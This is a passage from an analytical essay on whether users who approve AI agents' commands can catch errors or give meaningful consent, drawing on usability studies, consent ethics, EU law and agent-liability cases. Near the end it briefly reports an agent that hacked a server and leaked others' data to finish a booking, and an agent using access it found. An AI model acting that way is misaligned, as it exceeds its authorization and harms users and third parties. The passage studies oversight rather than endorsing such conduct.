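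An agent's request could mislead people in the same way. If a prompt reads "Turn off the firewall while the update installs", many users would expect the firewall to come back on afterward. But it comes back on only if the agent runs a later command, which it may omit or, if the update fails, never reach.

How well people do also depends on the task. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues asked 447 people to write policies for a smart home and to find problems in existing rules. Over 90% wrote a suitable policy in some scenarios, and nobody did in others. Participants also didn't always mind the patterns that analysis tools flag as problems, much as many of Yan's participants were happy to let the agent call the airport.

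### Checking what a language model wrote

In all these studies, people wrote the formulas and rules. Language models now write many of them, and the user has to check the result. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people who worked in areas such as marketing and sales and had no professional experience in programming or data science. A model had written and run code to analyze a television company's sales. Participants saw only a plain-language account of what the code did and found. The researchers had corrected this account where it didn't match the code.

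The conditions favored careful review. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three people who did best received a $6 bonus on top of $8. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before they judged it, so they couldn't skip the text, as users can with an approval prompt.

The participants still missed serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge. The model's search for ways to maximize sales covered only levels of advertising spending that the company had already tried. None of the ten objected, although the company could obviously spend more than it ever had. The model's explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most participants missed that too. Like the people who checked spreadsheets, they noticed stated mistakes more easily than omissions.

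Despite their lack of training, participants found many real flaws, most of which involved technical content. Their review had some value, but Virk and Liu conclude that nobody could rely on it.

For a second survey, Virk and Liu recruited 18 more people and changed the explanations. Some explanations divided the AI's method into separate steps, and others also gave two alternatives for each step. In one task, the AI had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000.

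| Explanation | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The separate steps probably made the single price easier to see, and the technical detail in the alternatives may have made it harder to see again. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, usually ones the alternatives didn't mention. Seeing other options may have made them think harder. With nine or ten people per group, chance could explain many of these differences. The second survey also used new AI responses, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

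Several participants wanted charts and concrete results instead of descriptions of methods. A spreadsheet can provide these quite naturally. Virk and Liu cite ColDeco, a tool that splits a model-written formula into extra columns so that users can inspect the intermediate results. Suppose a user asks for her customers' last names and the model writes:

`=RIGHT(A2,LEN(A2)-FIND(" ",A2))`

She may have no idea what this means. But if one column shows where the formula cuts each name and the next shows what is left, she can see that it turns "Ana Maria Lopez" into "Maria Lopez". She doesn't need to understand `FIND` to know that this is wrong, as long as she looks at that row.

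Checking a model's database queries can be hard even for people who know SQL. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared 20 SQL users as they answered questions from a database. When a model wrote the queries, they spent 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% when they wrote the queries themselves. This gap in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The number of correct answers per hour was nearly the same either way. Users without SQL training can't check the query at all and would have to judge it by whether the answer looks right.

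### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The shop owner has several advantages over someone who approves an agent's command. She knows roughly what she earned last year, so a total that is far too low will surprise her. She also sees the total as soon as she enters the formula and can correct it in seconds. The agent's user may not know what is in the folder named in the command, and usually has to decide before seeing any result, unless the software offers a preview. Since people with the shop owner's advantages still miss many errors, the agent's user is unlikely to catch errors reliably.

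On the other hand, she has only one action to judge. People who inspect a whole spreadsheet have to divide their attention among many cells, and Panko recommends limiting this work to about an hour at a time because it is so tiring. A user who sees two prompts a day could give each her full attention. That may not be enough, since 18 of 42 people misjudged when the lights would come on under an automation rule that was one sentence long.

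A user can also deny a command without finding the exact mistake, for example because it mentions a folder she never asked the agent to touch, whereas the students had to point to the faulty cell. Some harmful actions, mainly those that visibly go beyond the task, are therefore easier to stop than spreadsheet errors. This advantage is much smaller when the agent names the right folder and the mistake is in an option she can't read.

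It also matters when the user catches a mistake. If the shop owner notices in March that December is missing, she can change `B12` to `B13`, and the spreadsheet will recalculate every formula that depends on the total. She may already have filed her tax return with the wrong figure, but she still has all her sales records. If she approves an agent's request to delete those records and notices the mistake in March, correcting the command won't bring them back.

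## Whether approval without understanding is meaningful consent

If a shop owner approves an agent's request to delete her sales records and later regrets it, the agent's developer can point out that she pressed "Allow". This treats her approval both as a check for mistakes and as a decision that makes her responsible for the loss.

Approval serves two purposes. As a safeguard, it should stop harmful actions, and a catch rate measures how often it does. As consent, it should give the agent a permission it would otherwise lack and move some of the responsibility to the user, which a catch rate doesn't measure. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so their approval was a poor safeguard, but someone could still argue that they consented to what was on the screen. Whether they did depends on how much a person has to understand in order to consent, a question that philosophers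 have mostly discussed in connection with medicine.

### Consent as a decision and consent as a record

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list five elements of informed consent that most writers on the subject accept: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. By this definition, a patient gives informed consent to an operation if her doctor describes it thoroughly, she understands what he tells her, she acts voluntarily, she is capable of deciding, and she agrees.

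Faden and Beauchamp think people use "informed consent" to mean two things. One is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. The other is effective consent, which only has to satisfy the rules of an institution such as a hospital or a court.

A person can give autonomous consent without giving legally valid consent, and vice versa. In one example, 19-year-old Carol decides after long thought to donate a kidney to her twin sister. Her decision is autonomous, but it has no legal effect because her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient hadn't.

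An "approved" entry in an agent's log shows that the user clicked the button, but not that she authorized the action in Faden and Beauchamp's fuller sense. They distinguish authorizing something from merely going along with it, as a child does who submits to a spanking from the school principal. Someone who authorizes an action uses her own authority to let another person carry it out and takes on some responsibility for the result, and she has to understand that she is doing so. A user who clicks "Allow" to get rid of a box probably doesn't understand that.

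*Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* argues, against Faden and Beauchamp, that legally effective consent is presented as reflecting an autonomous decision, even if it doesn't. A developer who cites an approval log to show that a user accepted responsibility is therefore claiming that she decided autonomously.

Even Faden and Beauchamp think the rules for consent should match autonomous decisions as closely as possible. Other things being equal, they prefer the set of rules that leads to more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them and accepts fewer decisions that weren't autonomous. By this standard, the prompts that raised comprehension in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues improved consent as well as safety.

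### How much research participants understand

Researchers who recruit patients for clinical trials usually give them a long form and a chance to ask questions. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of what participants, or the parents of children in a trial, had understood:

| What participants should have understood | Share who did |
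|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| The possible risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The use of a placebo | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

These shares hadn't risen in 30 years. They partly measure memory, since some studies questioned people months or years after they had agreed. They also vary a lot. In another review, *The reality of informed consent*, the share of participants who knew that taking part was voluntary ranged from 53.6% to 96% across most studies, and one study found 85% among urban participants and 21% among rural ones.

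Few experts accept that much medical research went ahead without valid consent, though that would follow if valid consent required people to understand everything on the form. Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* describes a panel that agreed on the facts people must understand before they join a biobank, a store of samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still missed some of these facts after reviewing the material and retaking the test. For several of the facts, over 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who hadn't understood them.

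### The case for requiring little understanding

In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) thinks the usual view, that consent requires comprehension, mistakes an aspiration for a minimum standard. He thinks researchers should try to make participants understand, but that a study isn't unethical just because they fail. He also objects that the usual view makes researchers entirely responsible for participants' comprehension and would end many otherwise ethical studies.

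Bromwich's argument in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (2014) covers trials that have passed independent review and are in the participant's own medical interest. Someone who misjudges the risks of such a trial still has her interests protected. A sandbox could protect an agent's user in a similar way. If it confines a script to a folder of copies, a user who misunderstands the script can't lose much by approving it.

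Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Researchers usually need extra blood samples, scans or biopsies, which add risk without helping the participant. A similar objection applies to agents. With GitHub's assisted permissions, for example, the user decides only on actions that the software hasn't cleared as safe, and misunderstanding those can do real damage.

Sreenivasan also suggests that we should respect a patient's agreement to join a trial she has misunderstood, because we would respect her refusal. Bromwich answers that someone who refuses keeps all her rights, whereas someone who consents permits an act that would otherwise wrong her. Likewise, a user who misreads a harmless command and denies it loses some time, but if she misreads an upload and approves it, someone else gets her files.

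Although Bromwich rejects Sreenivasan's argument, she and Millum also think valid consent requires little understanding. A person has to understand that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. She needn't understand the risks or the purpose. People lend their cars without asking why the borrower needs them, and patients join trials whose risks nobody fully knows.

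In their account, disclosure has a different purpose: to keep the person asking for consent from controlling the decision. They compare two trials of the same drug. In one, the researcher knows of two risks and mentions both. In the other, the researcher also knows of a third risk but mentions only the first two. Both participants understand the same facts, but only the consent given to the honest researcher is valid.

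A researcher must therefore disclose what she knows if she has reason to think it relevant and believes the participant would expect to hear it, and she must do so in a form he can understand. If she explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls his decision just as she would by saying nothing. Millum and Bromwich add that researchers may undermine consent if they keep using explanations they know don't work when better ones are available.

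On their account, an agent's developer therefore has greater obligations than its user. Anthropic accepts that non-technical workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands. A developer who agrees but still shows those workers only the command is in much the same position as the researcher who speaks English to the Spanish speaker.

The account is most vulnerable where it separates an act from its consequences. Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient an injection that will certainly blind him. She clearly tells him this, but he isn't listening and agrees. If the blindness is only a consequence of the injection, his consent is valid on this account, which is hard to accept. If the blindness is part of what he consents to, he has to understand it. But then other serious and certain effects seem to be part of what he consents to as well, so valid consent would require more than a little understanding.

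Millum and Bromwich offer a possible answer in their discussion of an inattentive volunteer for experimental brain surgery. They say that enrolling him may be wrong even if his consent is valid, because researchers also have a duty of care. But the blinded patient would probably complain that he never agreed to lose his sight, and a duty of care doesn't account for that complaint.

### What "run the analysis script" authorizes

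Suppose the shop owner asks an agent why her sales fell in September. The agent proposes "Run the analysis script", and she approves. The script adds up sales by month, but it also uploads her customer list to an outside company. The instruction to upload the list is in a file that the prompt doesn't show.

The user knew that the agent would run a script and calculate her monthly sales, but not that it would send 4,000 names and addresses to strangers. All of these descriptions are true of the same run of the program, so we have to choose one before we can say whether she authorized it.

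Millum and Bromwich decide what a person has consented to by asking what the two sides have communicated, given the context. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has agreed to a needle in the arm and the loss of a small amount of blood, but not to the loss of two pints, even though taking two pints is also drawing blood. Similarly, a shop owner who approves "Run the analysis script" understands that the agent will read her sales figures and produce a result. She hasn't authorized an upload, because the agent didn't tell her about one.

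Agreeing to run a script can mean agreeing to everything in it, as the developer might argue, since Faden and Beauchamp accept that people can authorize broadly as well as narrowly. A programmer who approves a script she wrote that morning probably does mean to approve all of it. But the shop owner would have to know that her permission was that broad. A patient who agreed to let a doctor do "something to your body" wouldn't have agreed to heart surgery, even though the description is true of any operation.

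Not knowing how the script adds up the sales matters much less. On Millum and Bromwich's account, consent changes what other people may do, so she needs to understand which permission she is giving. The upload gives another company her customers' addresses, but a different method of addition wouldn't give anyone a new permission. Mechanisms do matter when a consequence depends on them. The way `rm` deletes files determined whether the owner of the holiday videos could get them back.

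The two accounts agree about the upload but disagree about some of the other things the shop owner might not know. The table uses Millum and Bromwich's reading of Faden and Beauchamp, which requires a person to understand whatever she would consider relevant to her decision.

| What she doesn't know | Faden and Beauchamp | Millum and Bromwich |
|---|---|---|
| How the script adds up sales | Her approval is valid | Her approval is valid |
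| It uploads the customer list | She didn't authorize the upload | She didn't authorize the upload |
| It will slow her laptop for two hours, as the prompt clearly says | Doubtful if she would have cared | Valid, even if she didn't take it in |
| It has a bug that nobody has discovered | Doubtful if she would have cared | Valid, because nobody withheld anything |

Millum and Bromwich seem to be right about the undiscovered bug. Almost all software has undiscovered bugs, so on the stricter view hardly anyone could validly agree to run a program. It doesn't follow that the shop owner should bear the cost of the bug, because permission to run the script isn't a promise to pay for its defects.

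Millum and Bromwich's rule about disclosure is harder to apply to the upload, because it depends on what the person asking for consent knows. The developer has never seen this script. The agent may have had the upload instruction in its model's input, but software can't owe anyone a duty. The closest medical case is a researcher who hasn't read the published reports of a drug's risks. They think her participants' consent is valid but that she has failed in her professional duty to stay informed. A comparable duty for developers would be to make an agent check what a script does before asking anyone to approve it.

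Even if the shop owner had understood the upload perfectly, she couldn't have authorized the whole of it, because consent waives only a person's own rights and the addresses are her customers' personal data. The same is true of many actions that affect people outside the conversation, such as the recipients of an e-mail.

### Trusting an agent as one trusts a surgeon

People often authorize work they don't understand. A patient lets a surgeon remove her gallbladder without knowing the technique, and a client lets a lawyer file motions the client couldn't explain. Faden and Beauchamp think that a patient can even autonomously authorize her doctor to make all her treatment decisions. She has to understand that she is handing over these decisions, but she doesn't have to understand each one. By analogy, a user could tell an agent to do whatever it takes to sort her photos, and her permission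 would cover commands she can't read.

Several things make such trust reasonable in medicine and law. Both sides know roughly where the permission ends, so a surgeon with permission to remove a gallbladder doesn't also operate on the patient's knee. Professionals have duties to keep up with their field and to tell patients and clients what they would expect to be told. Patients and clients can sue them for negligence.

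Agents meet these conditions only in part. A sandbox can limit an agent more firmly than a promise limits a surgeon, because software enforces the limits. Without a sandbox, an agent may be able to use any access it finds, as in the PocketOS case. No professional body licenses or disciplines agents. Users can't sue an agent, so they depend on what its developer owes them under contracts and general law.

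Faden and Beauchamp think that a person who authorizes an action shares responsibility for it, or takes on all of it, assuming the other party acts responsibly and without negligence. Valid consent to surgery therefore doesn't make a patient answerable for a surgeon's carelessness. Similarly, even if a user's delegation to an agent is valid, it doesn't excuse the developer for designing the agent badly.

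A developer who defends approval prompts as a form of delegation, saying that users can trust the agent's expertise, can't easily claim that each click was the user's own judgment. Similarly, a dentist who asked a patient to approve a drill bit couldn't later say that the choice had been the patient's, because the patient was relying on the dentist to know about drill bits.

### Consent and oversight in EU law

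The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. To give informed consent, a person must at least know who is responsible for processing her data and for what purposes. Written requests must use clear and plain language. The company must be able to show that she agreed, but it doesn't have to test whether she understood. This is effective consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, and it rests mainly on disclosure.

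A card that reads "Run the analysis script" doesn't name the outside company or its purpose, so it would not be a valid request for consent to process any of the shop owner's own data. To process her customers' data, the companies would need the customers' consent or another legal basis, such as a contract with them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

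These rules are based on the assumption that oversight without understanding is inadequate, but most agents for coding or household tasks fall outside the high-risk category. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 14 doesn't make an overseer liable for whatever she approves.

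### Who answers for what an agent does

In August 2026 a US appeals court considered whether the user or the developer is accessing a website when an AI agent uses it. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site, and in March it won an injunction under federal and Californian laws against unauthorized computer access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains why the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, with the agent's help, had accessed Amazon's computers, and Perplexity hadn't.

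McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person". That description did not settle whether users are responsible for everything their agents do. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, which covers compensation for harm. It was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the federal law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

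The decision depended on the path the data took, not on what users understood or approved. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* says the result could differ if the provider's servers contacted the website directly, the provider controlled the user's passwords, or the agent acted without a specific instruction.

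Users aren't necessarily safe either, because Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against them. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves users.

Approval could matter more in disputes about authority. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that US courts will draw on agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. A user's command or permission setting could then be evidence that she expressly authorized an action. A court might also infer authority if she had repeatedly let the agent do something without stepping in. A user who has clicked through 50 similar prompts could therefore appear to have given more authority than a cautious user, even though she understood less.

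Agency law also allows for approval after the fact, so a person who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorized act may count as having authorized it. The shop owner doesn't seem to have authorized the upload in this way, because she didn't know about it when she used the script's sales figures.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay have proposed five factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional, as summarized in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. One factor is the gap between what a person directed and what the system did, so a court could consider the upload separately from the sales calculation. The factors aren't yet part of any recognized legal test.

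Companies have had little success in blaming the software. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a discount, was a separate legal entity. The tribunal made the airline pay, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* The same article describes a case from a discussion paper published in Singapore in May 2026. A user asks her agent to book a class at midnight, and it hacks a server to get her data and leaks other people's data. She had approved only the booking, and the people whose data leaked had not approved any of it. The agent's reasoning showed that it would normally have checked with her but assumed she was asleep.

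Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. By contrast, two US senators announced a bill on 1 October that could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable if those agents hack something. A contract term like the provider's may decide whether the provider or the shop pays for the upload, but it doesn't bind the shop's customers, who never agreed to it.
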